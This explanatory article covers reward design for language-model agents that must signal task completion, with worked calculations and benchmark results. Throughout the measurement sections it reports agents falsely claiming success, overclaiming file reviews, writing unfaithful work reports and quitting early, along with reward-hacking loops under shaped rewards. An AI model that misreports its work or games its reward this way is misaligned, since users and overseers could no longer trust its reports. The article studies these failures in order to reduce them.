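# Reward design for language-model agents that must signal when a task is finished

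## How a language-model agent ends a task and how it is rewarded

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step in software or a simulated world, such as a web browser, a code repository or a virtual house. In many such systems, nothing outside the model indicates that the task is over, so the model has to end the attempt itself with a dedicated action, which developers name finish, submit, done, terminate or stop. Some agents stop with the work half done, while others continue until they reach a limit. Developers train this decision largely by reinforcement learning. They choose how to score what the agent does with a number called the reward, which is known as reward design, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

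### One run of a phone agent

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileGUI-RL*, trained an agent to operate emulated Android phones. It receives an instruction in ordinary language, for instance to set a recurring alarm for weekdays at 7 AM. At each step the model gets an observation, made up of the current screenshot, the instruction and the history of earlier steps. It writes out some reasoning and then one action in a fixed format. The emulator executes the action, the screen changes, and the new screenshot opens the next step. The agent can tap a point, swipe, type, press a system button such as Back or Home, wait, or give a written answer to a question. One further action, terminate, ends the task and carries a status, success or failure. If the agent has not used it within 25 steps, the run ends anyway. (A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to its end. Papers also write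 rollout, trajectory or episode.)

With the alarm as the task, a run can end in five ways:

- Correct completion: the alarm is in place as requested, and the agent calls terminate(success).
- False completion: the agent calls terminate(success), but the phone holds no such alarm. Perhaps it saved one for 7 PM.
- Invalid completion: the final call is one that the software cannot accept, such as terminate with no status. The alarm itself may be in perfect order.
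- Surrender: the agent calls terminate(failure), openly reporting that it did not manage the task.
- Cut-off: the 25th step passes with no finish signal at all.

Premature completion, which is sending a finish signal while required work is still undone, overlaps with false completion. An agent that saves the alarm and declares success before switching on the weekday repeat has done both. The agent with the 7 PM alarm may have gone through every screen it needed to and got one wrong, in which case its claim is false but not premature.

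How often runs are cut off depends partly on the step limit. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a small model on text-adventure quests that take four steps when played perfectly. The model solved 55% of them with a limit of six steps and 88% with a limit of sixteen. Some environments also end runs before the limit is reached. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) tests agents that move through a building to answer questions about it, and a detector ends the run if the agent's position doesn't change for eight consecutive steps.

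The finish signal is easy to confuse with the end-of-text token, the special symbol that ends each of a language model's replies. When the task is a single reply, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, the token also serves as the finish signal. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the token as the end of the episode in ordinary language-model training, whereas in classic reinforcement learning the environment ends the episode when the agent reaches a goal, fails or runs out of budget. An agent's run contains many replies. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's set-up, every action ends with an end-of-text token, and the environment then executes the action and returns a separate flag for whether the run is over. The phone agent therefore produces up to 25 end-of-text tokens per run and at most one finish signal.

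*ReAct Agent*, a standard agent that the UK AI Security Institute supplies for evaluations, separates ending a reply from ending the task. Its loop continues until the model calls submit(). If the model stops calling tools without submitting, the agent prompts it to continue or submit. This distinction matters for reward design because a penalty on long replies changes how much the agent writes at each step, but only a reward that depends on the finish signal directly affects when it stops.

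### Learning from whole runs

In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation in which the agent acts, and the policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the policy is the language model. The return is the sum of the rewards collected over a run. Classic reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but nearly all language-model training counts them at full weight, as Yang and colleagues note. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

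The simplest reward is given only at the end of a run. In *MobileRL* (2025), which concerns another phone agent with a Finish action, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The main appeal of this completion reward is that maximising the expected return is the same as maximising the success rate. It requires a verifier, which is a model, test or rule that decides whether the task was achieved. Shi and colleagues use a large vision-language model, which receives the instruction and the last few screenshots and answers yes or no.

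A completion reward is sparse. In a 25-step run, the first 24 steps receive no reward, and the final reward doesn't show which action went wrong. A dense reward gives rewards or penalties at many steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Programming Language Correction* (Gupta, Kanade and Shevade, 2018) used one for an agent that repaired students' C programs. The agent received a small penalty for every step, a larger one for every edit, a small reward for an edit that removed an error, and the maximum reward when the program compiled. The environment ended the run at that point, so the agent did not have to learn when to finish. Reward shaping means adding rewards and penalties to a completion reward to guide learning. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions, but most shaping has no such guarantee.

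Wang and Ammanabrolu found that dense rewards, given at each turn, sped up training, though the final performance and its stability depended heavily on the learning algorithm. But every added reward term is one more thing the agent can exploit. Yang and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the agent earned points for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

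Several of the agents described here learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores a run against other runs on the same task. The software lets the model attempt the task several times, computes the return $R_i$ of each run, and converts it into a group-relative advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean return and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. Dividing by $\sigma_R$ rescales large and small differences between runs to a similar spread, though some variants skip this step. Training then raises the probability of what the model wrote in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it in runs with a negative one. If the phone agent tries the alarm task eight times under a 0-or-1 completion reward and succeeds three times, the mean return is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success gets an advantage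 of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77.

Every step in a run shares the same advantage. Shi and colleagues assign it this way, and *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) likewise spreads a web agent's final reward over all its steps. A sensible opening tap in a failed run is therefore discouraged as much as the mistaken terminate call that caused the failure, and training separates the two only over many runs. The advantage is zero when all the runs in a group score the same, so a group of eight failures or eight equally scored successes provides no training signal. Shi and colleagues discard batches in which every run fails, and they give shorter successes higher rewards so that successes seldom score the same.

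The bare completion reward also gives zero for every kind of failure, whether the agent falsely claims completion, gives up or is cut off. An agent that is unsure whether it has finished therefore loses no reward by claiming success, and one that would fail a hard task anyway loses none by quitting at step three. Shi and colleagues write that agents trained on sparse rewards often learn to "give up" early, and they add a penalty against it. This is a general observation with no count of how often it happens, but one would expect it from a reward that treats all failures alike.

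### From navigation to a four-part reward

Navigation researchers faced the problem of how an agent should signal that it has finished before language-model agents existed. In some early experiments, a run ended in success as soon as the agent came close enough to its goal. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended against this because an agent might reach the goal by chance without recognising that it had arrived. They proposed a dedicated action, DONE. Evaluators would judge the agent's position when it used the action, and a run without it would count as a failure however near the agent had come. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) likewise required the agent to call STOP within 0.1 metres of a valid viewpoint of the object. *FindView* (Ishikawa and Aoki, 2022) gives an example of a training reward for such an agent. The agent turned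 a virtual camera one degree at a time until its view matched a target image, and had to call stop within 5,000 steps. The reward for stopping was 100/(error + 10), with the error in degrees, so a perfect stop earned 10 and a stop 90 degrees off still earned 1. The penalty was 100 for running out of steps and 0.01 for each step taken. A "warmer-colder" term added 0.1 for every degree the agent moved closer to the target and subtracted 0.1 for every degree it moved away. On indoor test scenes, the trained agent called stop in at least 99% of runs, and at least 97% of those stops were exact. Rewarding inexact stops did no visible harm there, presumably because turning a few more degrees always earned more.

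Current agents still use much of this scheme. *HiRO-Nav* (2026), an agent that reasons in text and must emit "end" when it has found an object, earns a reward of 10 for success, loses 0.01 per step and earns a further reward for getting closer. Some designs now penalize wrong stops more harshly. *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) subtracts 1 for a STOP more than three metres from the goal.

*Where to Look* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward for a language-model agent that moves through a simulated home until its view exactly matches a target image, then issues Stop. Four parts of this reward apply to almost any agent that ends its own runs.

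| Event | Reward in Li and colleagues | Counterpart for the phone agent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct finish | +1.0 for Stop at the target | terminate(success) with the right alarm in place | To make doing the task and then ending it the best outcome |
| Wrong finish | −0.5 for Stop anywhere else | terminate(success) without the right alarm | To put a price on guessing |
| Invalid action | −0.01 for output that does not parse, +0.005 for output that does | A tap with no coordinates | To keep the output in a usable format |
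| Ordinary step | −0.01 | Any tap, swipe or wait | To favour shorter runs |

The entries add up within a step, so the agent loses a net 0.005 for a well-formed move and 0.02 for an unreadable one. Thirty well-formed moves lose it 0.15, less than a third of the penalty for one wrong Stop. A fifth term rewards progress, giving roughly one point per metre for each new closest approach to the target. It gives nothing for covering old ground, so the agent can't collect reward by walking back and forth. This term can outweigh the other four: an agent that gets two metres nearer and then stops in the wrong place still gains about 1.45 points overall. A simulator can compute the distance to the target exactly, but a phone has no ready measure of how close the agent is to having set an alarm.

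The results partly support the reward. Training with it raised an untrained model's success rate from 0% to 26.2% and eliminated false stops, which had been 100% of the few stops the model made. A model that had already imitated expert runs improved much less, from 50.8% to 51.4%, and imitation alone had already eliminated its false stops. Li and colleagues credit the progress term for the untrained model's gain, but they did not vary the entries one at a time, so the effect of the −0.5 by itself is unknown.

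The table has no separate row for several endings from the alarm example. The navigation agent has no way to give up, and if it is cut off, it receives no final reward or penalty, only the accumulated step penalties. The format penalty applies to text that does not parse, but a well-formed action can still fail when the simulator tries to execute it. *Answering Without Arriving* records this distinction explicitly. In the simulated home, a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was and incurs the same penalty as any other step. The phone agent can call terminate(failure), get its last call wrong after doing everything else right, or tap where there is no button. Its designer has to choose a reward value for each.

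## Measuring how and when an agent stops

A designer cannot tell from the success rate alone which reward value to change. A phone agent that fails 60% of its tasks might be declaring success too early, or it might be running into the 25-step limit. A penalty on early finishes could help in the first case but not the second. Before changing any reward, a designer should run the current agent and log four things for each run: what ended it, how much of the budget it had used, the true state of the task at the finish signal, and what the agent claimed. For the agent that saved the alarm at the wrong time, the entry might read "terminate at step 9 of 25; alarm present, but for 7 PM; claim: success".

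### What ended the run

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) records how runs end when agents act as patient advocates. Its 47 simulated cases are based on real ones. In a typical case, a patient needs a new walker, and the agent has to find out which insurer pays, obtain a prescription and place the order. The agent can take up to 150 actions, with the number remaining shown in the prompt, and it closes the case by calling finish. Fourteen models attempted every case three times, and 1,053 of the 1,974 runs missed at least one required outcome.

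In 744 of those incomplete runs (71%), the agent called finish with required work still open. Another 219 reached the 150-action limit, and the rest ended in other ways. Only 3% of the early finishes came before the agent had performed any operation on the case. Gemini 3.7 Flash used about 46 actions per case, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the limit, whereas Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs.

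In this benchmark, an agent that reaches the limit may still call finish once. If the log recorded only the last action, such a run would look like a voluntary stop, so the log needs a separate field for why the run ended. Invalid completions also need their own label.

### How much of the budget the agent used

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer runs, in which agents submit successive versions of their work and software grades each one. On the AutoLab benchmark, seven models worked on 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agent ended 65.6% of the 665 runs, at a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, a set of software-engineering tasks with a 20-hour cap, 77.4% of runs ended early, at a median of 53% of the cap. FrontierSWE does not record why a run ended, but 98.5% of the runs that ended early had a graded submission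 in their last 5%, which suggests that the agent submitted its work and stopped.

The agents tended to stop just after a submission, whether or not it had improved their score. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop set a new best score 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs. The current score did not predict stopping, and agents checked the clock in only 10.1% of runs. Even so, when they stopped on their own, they claimed the task was complete 86.7% of the time.

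These claims are not all false completions, because "complete" is loosely defined when a program can often still be made faster. But stopping early did lower final scores. Zheng and colleagues compared each run that ended early with other runs by the same model on the same task that were still working and were within five points of it at that moment. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

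The share of budget used also changes how models compare. The figures below cover four of the seven AutoLab models. They show the points gained after the first 5% of the budget, divided either by the time allowed or by the time the agent worked.

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median budget used | Gain per budget allowed (rank of 7) | Gain per budget worked (rank of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
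| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rank last when progress is measured against the time allowed, but first when it is measured against the time they worked. The second measure favors models that stop early, because early progress is easier. However, when all seven models are compared between 5% and 20% of the budget, these two still rank first and third. Their low final scores seem to result largely from stopping early, and a designer who saw only those scores would probably have concluded that they were worse at the work.

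### Setting the claim against the truth

To find false completions, the designer compares the agent's claim with the true state of the task. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, set up their benchmark for this comparison. Agents write code that controls two simulated robot arms in 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks or opening a microwave. An agent ends an attempt by calling done with a short report and a true-or-false success claim. A hidden verifier then checks the physical outcome and never tells the agent the result. The benchmark covers nine combinations of a model and its surrounding software, with 675 attempts in total. Adding up the published counts gives this table:

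| | Task achieved | Task not achieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent claims success | 173 | 74 | 247 |
| Agent claims failure | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| No claim | 9 | 345 | 354 |
| Total | 184 | 491 | 675 |

The 74 attempts in the top row's second column are the false completions. The false-completion rate depends on what they are divided by:

- 74 of 247 success claims, or 30%, were false. This is the figure a user needs when deciding whether to trust a claim.
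- 74 of 491 failed attempts, or 15%, ended in a claim of success. This looks mild only because 345 of the failures ended with no claim, nearly all of them at a limit.
- 74 of the 146 failed attempts with a claim, or 51%, ended in a claim of success. This is probably the most useful figure for reward design, because it describes the choice that the reward is meant to change.

All three depend on the verifier, which can make mistakes of its own.

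A low count of false claims can also be misleading when an agent makes few claims. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false claim in 75 attempts, but it made only five claims of any kind because it hit a limit in 69 attempts. GPT-6 Astra ended 72 of its 75 attempts itself, and only 3 of its 57 success claims were false. Of Gemini 3.6 Flash's 37 claims, 19 were false claims of success. The agents' reports of failure were nearly always accurate, with 72 of 74 correct.

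The table is meaningful only if the agent can report failure and sometimes does. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated personal apps and write "success" or "fail" to a database at the end. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome, so Advani excluded them. In the other two, which ran older models such as GPT-4o, agents claimed success in 1,425 of 1,879 failures with a recorded status (76%). This excludes 3,120 runs with no status.

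Claims in free text are harder to score. Advani sorted the closing messages of 1,730 failed customer-service runs by their wording and found 616 false claims of success, 753 admissions of failure and 361 ambiguous cases. Vasudevan and colleagues had two reviewers label the closing summary of each patient-advocacy run, and the reviewers agreed only moderately (0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) were false, but 34% of all summaries mixed finished and unfinished work and could not be counted either way. Requiring a status in the final call, as the phone agent's terminate action does, avoids most of these scoring problems.

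### Checking the work as well as the result

In some tasks, the end state does not show whether the agent did the particular work it was asked to do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents OverclaimBench, which is built around such tasks. Agents review a set of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and the log of their tool calls shows which files they opened. A file counts as read if at least one line unique to it reached the model.

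In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%) across 12 models, agents left at least one file unread. In their final reports on these runs, agents falsely claimed a full review in 409 cases, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152, so 80.4% of these reports were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32%.

These rates are not typical of agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler file sets did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against generalising. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers in real sessions, and found that 37% of them contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate collection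 of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected when a user objected, 69% had overstated the task's success.

### Stopping too soon and carrying on too long

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave agents a broken web application under continuous traffic and up to an hour to repair it. The agent declares when it is done. Software then monitors the service for three minutes and checks that the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger. The benchmark has 20 tasks, and ten models made 3,000 attempts. Each task has a reference solution, so one can tell from the logs when an agent had applied the whole repair and how long it continued afterwards.

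Agents applied the whole repair in 1,638 runs, yet 672 of those runs failed. In 340 of these failures, the only problem was that the service was still unhealthy. Sometimes the repair needed time to work, for instance while a backlog of jobs drained, and the agent sent the finish signal too soon. More often the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent still had to clear and waiting would not have fixed. To tell these cases apart, a designer can log the state of the task at the finish signal and again after a settling period. If the service recovers unaided, the agent only needed to wait; otherwise, the agent probably still had work to do.

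Carrying on for longer did not generally help either. Agents that declared the task finished within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for those that took two to ten minutes and 19% for those that took longer. One reason is that agents kept changing things. After a full repair, runs with no further changes passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for runs with more changes. Some agents fixed a setting and then raised it past its safe maximum.

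Differences in task difficulty don't explain the pattern. Fu and colleagues compared runs within each of 12 tasks, and on 11 of them the agents that declared within two minutes did better than those that waited at least five. The average gap was 20 percentage points. But an agent may have waited because it could see that the service was still failing, in which case the failure caused the delay. In another 325 runs the agent never declared, and only 8 of those had a repaired system, so few good repairs went undeclared.

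A reward that only made agents signal completion later would help the agent whose backlog is still draining, but would give the agent that keeps adjusting settings more time to do damage.

### Telling a stopping problem from a lack of ability

An agent may also finish early because it has nothing left to try. Penalising the finish signal would then mostly turn early finishes into cut-offs. The penalty's usefulness therefore depends on whether the agent could have done the missing work.

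In OverclaimBench, the agent clearly could have read every file, since each set fitted within every model's context window and opening a file is trivial for a coding agent. The AutoLab comparison also points to a stopping problem, because other runs by the same model kept improving after reaching about the same score. This evidence is weaker, since those agents chose to continue and may have had a promising idea. A direct test would be to refuse the finish signal and tell the agent to keep working. Zheng and colleagues cite one such trial, in which scores rose by 7–25%, but it covered only three selected runs.

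Fu and colleagues conclude from the Incident-Arena results that agents are held back mainly by not knowing when to stop, but their counts only partly support this. Of the 1,928 failures with a usable action log, 1,256 lacked the full repair. On tasks with several faults, agents declared 549 of 595 partial repairs complete, which shows poor judgement about stopping, but to succeed they would also have had to find the rest of the repair. In CodeActionBench, 172 of the 491 failed attempts had no confirmed intermediate checkpoint, which looks much more like a lack of ability than poor judgement about stopping.

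Vasudevan and colleagues tested ability by giving two models a verified route, a sequence of steps known to complete the case without breaking its rules on matters such as patient consent. The share of runs that reached every outcome and followed the rules rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. They conclude that the main difficulty for these models is finding the route. That seems right but incomplete, because a route also shows the agent when to stop, so the experiment makes both the search and the stopping decision easier. Giving the agent only the list of required outcomes would help to separate the two effects.

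If runs end early for either reason, a larger action limit is unlikely to help, because the limit affects only the runs that reach it. Doubling BABA-Bench's limit of 150 actions would leave Gemini 3.7 Flash with the same 87 incomplete runs, unless seeing a larger number in the prompt made it work for longer. Inkling might benefit, because it often uses all its actions.

When an agent quits with budget left, outside software can use the remainder by starting the agent again. Zheng and colleagues used recorded runs to calculate the effect of starting a fresh run each time an agent quit and keeping the best graded submission. Scores rose by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. Returning the last attempt's result instead scored 7.7 and 8.6 points below a single run, respectively. The method requires a grade for each attempt and a clean starting point for the next one. An agent working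 on someone's actual phone has neither, so its first decision to finish has to be correct.

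## Working out what a set of rewards makes the agent prefer

Once the designer knows how an agent ends its runs, they can do a short calculation to find which ending a proposed set of rewards favours before paying for training. A correct finish adds $R$ to the total reward, a wrong finish subtracts $W$, each step subtracts $c$, and surrender adds $S$, which can be zero or negative. The calculation also uses $p$, the probability that the work would count as a success if the agent claimed completion now.

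### When more steps are worth their cost

An agent that claims success earns $R$ with probability $p$ and loses $W$ otherwise. On average, the claim is worth

$$pR - (1-p)W = p(R+W) - W$$

Suppose that $k$ more steps would raise the chance of success from $p$ to $q$. A claim made after those steps is worth $q(R+W) - W$, less the $kc$ that the steps cost. Subtracting the value of claiming now shows that continuing pays when

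$$(q-p)(R+W) > kc$$

The steps already taken drop out, because the agent has paid for them either way.

Suppose the phone agent has saved an alarm but is unsure about the weekday repeat. A correct finish earns $R = 1$, each step carries a penalty of $c = 0.02$, and a wrong finish carries a penalty of $W$. The agent's chance of success is 0.30 now and would be 0.45 after ten more steps, which would reduce its reward by 0.20. If $W = 0$, the higher chance of success adds 0.15 to the expected reward, so the agent does better to stop. If $W = 0.5$, it adds 0.225, so the agent does better to continue. The two options break even at $W = 1/3$.

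In this comparison, the penalty $W$ appears only in the sum $R+W$, so raising $R$ to 1.5 would have the same effect as adding the penalty, as would cutting $c$ to 0.0133. The penalty and the larger $R$ lead to different preferences only when the agent has some other way to end the run.

The ratio $(R+W)/c$ is often a useful summary of the rewards. It gives the number of steps worth taking to turn certain failure into certain success. In the example the ratio is 50 without the penalty and 75 with it, so a gain of 0.15 in the chance of success justifies 7.5 steps without the penalty and 11.25 with it. The navigation reward of Li and colleagues, which deducts a net 0.005 per well-formed move, has a ratio of 300, and HiRO-Nav's has a ratio of 1,000. If we ignore their progress terms, ten more moves are worthwhile when they raise the chance of success by at least about 0.033 under the first reward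 and 0.01 under the second. Deductions that small give an agent little reason to stop while it can still improve its position.

The choice of $k$ matters. Opening the alarm's settings doesn't make the alarm any more correct, so a comparison that looks one step ahead would favour stopping even where a ten-step plan pays. The agent has to compare stopping with the best plan it has. Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, give the exact form of this comparison for agents that take noisy measurements, for example to locate the highest copper concentration in a region, and then stop and answer. Each measurement costs 1 and a correct answer pays $\lambda$. If $r_t(h)$ is the best chance of a correct answer after the history $h$, the value of being in that position is

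$$V_t(h) = \max\Big\{\lambda\, r_t(h),\ \max_a \big(-1 + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}]\big)\Big\}$$

The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the value of taking the best next measurement and acting optimally afterwards. Russo and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, an agent that stops whenever the first term is at least as large as the second acts optimally. Their $\lambda$ corresponds to the ratio $(R+W)/c$. *ICMAPE* (2026) uses the same form of reward for several agents working together, with −1 for each query and $\lambda$ times the chance of being right.

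A designer may find it easier to name a success rate than to say how many steps a success is worth. Russo and colleagues set a target success rate, such as 90%, and adjust the penalty for each step during training. They lower the penalty when the agent misses the target, which lengthens runs, and raise it when the agent exceeds the target. With learned rules for choosing measurements, their agents met the target on four artificial tasks and on the copper data. The same adjustment could work for a language-model agent if longer runs raise its success rate. If the agent can't do the task, the penalty will fall to zero and the agent will still miss the target.

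### Claiming, surrendering and checking

An agent that can also surrender compares the value of a claim with $S$. Claiming is better when $p(R+W) - W > S$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{S+W}{R+W}$$

With $R = 1$, the threshold moves as follows.

| Penalty for a wrong finish ($W$) | Reward for surrender ($S$) | Claiming is better when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
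| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The first row is the bare completion reward, under which any chance of success makes it better for the agent to claim completion. The last row has the same effect, because a designer who penalises every unsuccessful ending equally, perhaps to discourage giving up, removes the reason to report failure truthfully. To deter false claims, the reward must penalise them more than truthful reports of failure.

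Allowing the agent to surrender can also change the result of the earlier example. With $W = 0.5$, claiming at once was worth −0.05, and working for ten more steps before claiming was worth −0.025. Both are worse than surrendering, which is worth 0, so the penalty that kept the agent working now leads it to give up. The agent can also let the step limit run out, which loses only what is deducted for the remaining steps if the designer attaches no penalty to a cut-off.

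The agent can choose its ending after the ten steps, so information it gathers before then is valuable. The comparison above leaves this out because it assumes that the agent will claim success whatever it finds. Suppose that two steps, with a total penalty of 0.04, would show for certain whether the alarm is right. With $W = 0.5$ and $S = 0$, the agent can look, then claim success if the alarm is right and surrender if it isn't. The expected reward is $0.30 \times 1 - 0.04 = 0.26$, far more than for claiming or surrendering without looking. Under the bare completion reward with the same step penalty, claiming without looking has an expected reward of 0.30, and looking first only lowers it by 0.04.

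A completion reward gives an agent a reason to check its work only when it could fix the errors it finds. Often it could, and checking then increases its expected reward by raising $q$. But at the end of its budget, or on a task beyond its ability, the agent gains nothing from learning that it has failed unless the rewards treat a false claim of success differently from an honest report of failure.

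### Ending early to escape the charges

Step penalties give the agent a second incentive to stop, one that has little to do with how much of the task is done. Suppose the phone agent needs 20 steps for a task and succeeds 30% of the time. With $R = 1$, $W = 0$ and $c = 0.02$, attempting the task is worth $0.30 - 0.40 = -0.10$, while ending the run at once is worth about zero. The agent would need to succeed more than 40% of the time for an attempt to be worthwhile. Adding a penalty of 0.5 for wrong finishes, with no penalty for giving up, raises that threshold to 60%.

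Termination bias is a preference for ending a run because continuing lowers the reward. An agent that settles on doing nothing or stopping at once is in an inaction trap. The danger is greatest early in training, when success rates are low and the agent may learn to quit before it learns to do the task. Positive step rewards have the opposite effect, because the agent earns more by continuing. In the reward used by Li and colleagues, the 0.005 bonus for well-formed output does no harm because the step penalty is twice as large. Without that penalty, an agent could keep collecting the bonus until the run reached its limit.

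Much of the evidence comes from imitation learning, in which software infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Nobody chooses the sign of the step reward with the ending in mind, and the method's formula or code can introduce a bias by accident. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a test for this with three states, adapted from an example by Kostrikov and colleagues. The agent can alternate between the first two states until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the run. The best policy is to keep going in the version where every reward is +1, and to end the run immediately in the version where every reward is −1.

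Two of three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) matched the expert when staying was right but did worse than random behaviour when leaving was right. The third succeeded at leaving and failed at staying. An agent trained with any of them could look competent on a task that suited that implementation's bias. Freire and colleagues trace the problem to code that treats the value of everything after the end as zero, which makes ending look bad when the ordinary rewards are positive and good when they are negative. The test takes little computing time, and a designer could adapt it to check a new training set-up before training a real agent with it.

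*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows how easily positive rewards lead to delay. In GAIL, a second model estimates the probability $D$ that a given step came from the expert, and the agent gets more reward for steps that look like the expert's. One common reward formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive. An idealised version gives a fixed reward for each expert step and nothing for any other. An agent could then follow the expert up to the last step and alternate forever between a wrong step and a right one, giving up one reward now for an endless series of later ones. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, looping is at least as good as finishing when $\gamma \geq 1 - \gamma^2$, which holds from about 0.62 upward. Most reinforcement learning uses values close to 1.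 With no discounting, two rounds of the loop already give more reward than finishing.

The other common formula, $\log D$, is always negative, so it pushes the agent to end the run. Jena and colleagues tested both formulas in small grid worlds. In two of these, the run ended only when the agent reached its goal, and the bias helped so much that the agent learned the task with $D$ fixed at 0.5, a constant penalty per step that contains no information from the expert. In three others, the agent could also end the run by failing. In one, it had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the run whether or not the red one was open. With negative rewards, the agent settled on inferior policies in these three worlds. It also did so with a known correction that learns a value for the state after the end, because the correction does not distinguish good endings from bad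 ones. The results are averages over only three training runs, but they agree with the arithmetic.

A constant step penalty therefore teaches the task only where success is the quickest way to end the episode. Jena and colleagues had disabled the environment's "done" action, so their agents had to find an exit in the grid, whereas an agent with a finish signal can end the episode at any step. Their remedy was a reward that can take either sign, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is positive for expert steps and negative for others. In the idealised case, neither looping nor ending early then yields a higher return than following the expert to the end.

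### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers add step-level rewards to speed up learning, and would like to do so without creating preferences of this kind. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of reward that allows it. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how near the task is to completion. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

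$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discounting, the added reward is the change in the score. The best policy under the original reward remains the best under the shaped one, however poor the scores are. Ng and colleagues also show that no other kind of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

Klassen (2016) illustrates the reason with a bicycle in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. Each move earns a reward of -1, and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns -1, so an agent with unlimited time does better riding in circles than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998, when a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for heading toward its goal, but not penalised for heading away, drove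 in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Potential-based shaping also subtracts 3 for each move back, so a move forward and a move back together earn -2, the same as without shaping.

The guarantee has a condition that matters a great deal for an agent that ends its own runs. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping over a run of $N$ steps. Every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel. If $U$ is the run's original return, the shaped return is

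$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does. The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where the agent stops, so it can change which policy is best. Grześ gives a case with two endings, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 with a potential of 10. If the starting potential is zero and there is no discounting, the shaped reward is 1,000 for the worthless ending and 110 for the good one. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends fixes this. A state where one run ends can keep its usual potential when another run passes through it.

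In the bicycle example, the goal is the only ending, so a non-zero potential there would add the same amount to every completed run. An agent with a finish signal can end a run in almost any state. Suppose the phone agent's potential rises to 0.2 when an alarm exists and to 0.4 when the alarm has the right time. If the agent then calls terminate without setting the weekday repeat, and the potential stays at 0.4, the shaping has in effect rewarded it with 0.4 for stopping halfway. If the potential is set to zero at the end, the terminate call receives a shaping reward of -0.4, and the agent gains nothing from the shaping by finishing early. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the rule also covers runs that a step limit cuts off.

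The progress term of Li and colleagues breaks this condition because it never subtracts reward it has already given, so an agent could stop in the wrong place and still end with a net gain. If the potential were zero at the end, the term would add the same total to every run from a given starting point, and a wrong stop would again earn 1.5 points less than a correct one, apart from step costs.

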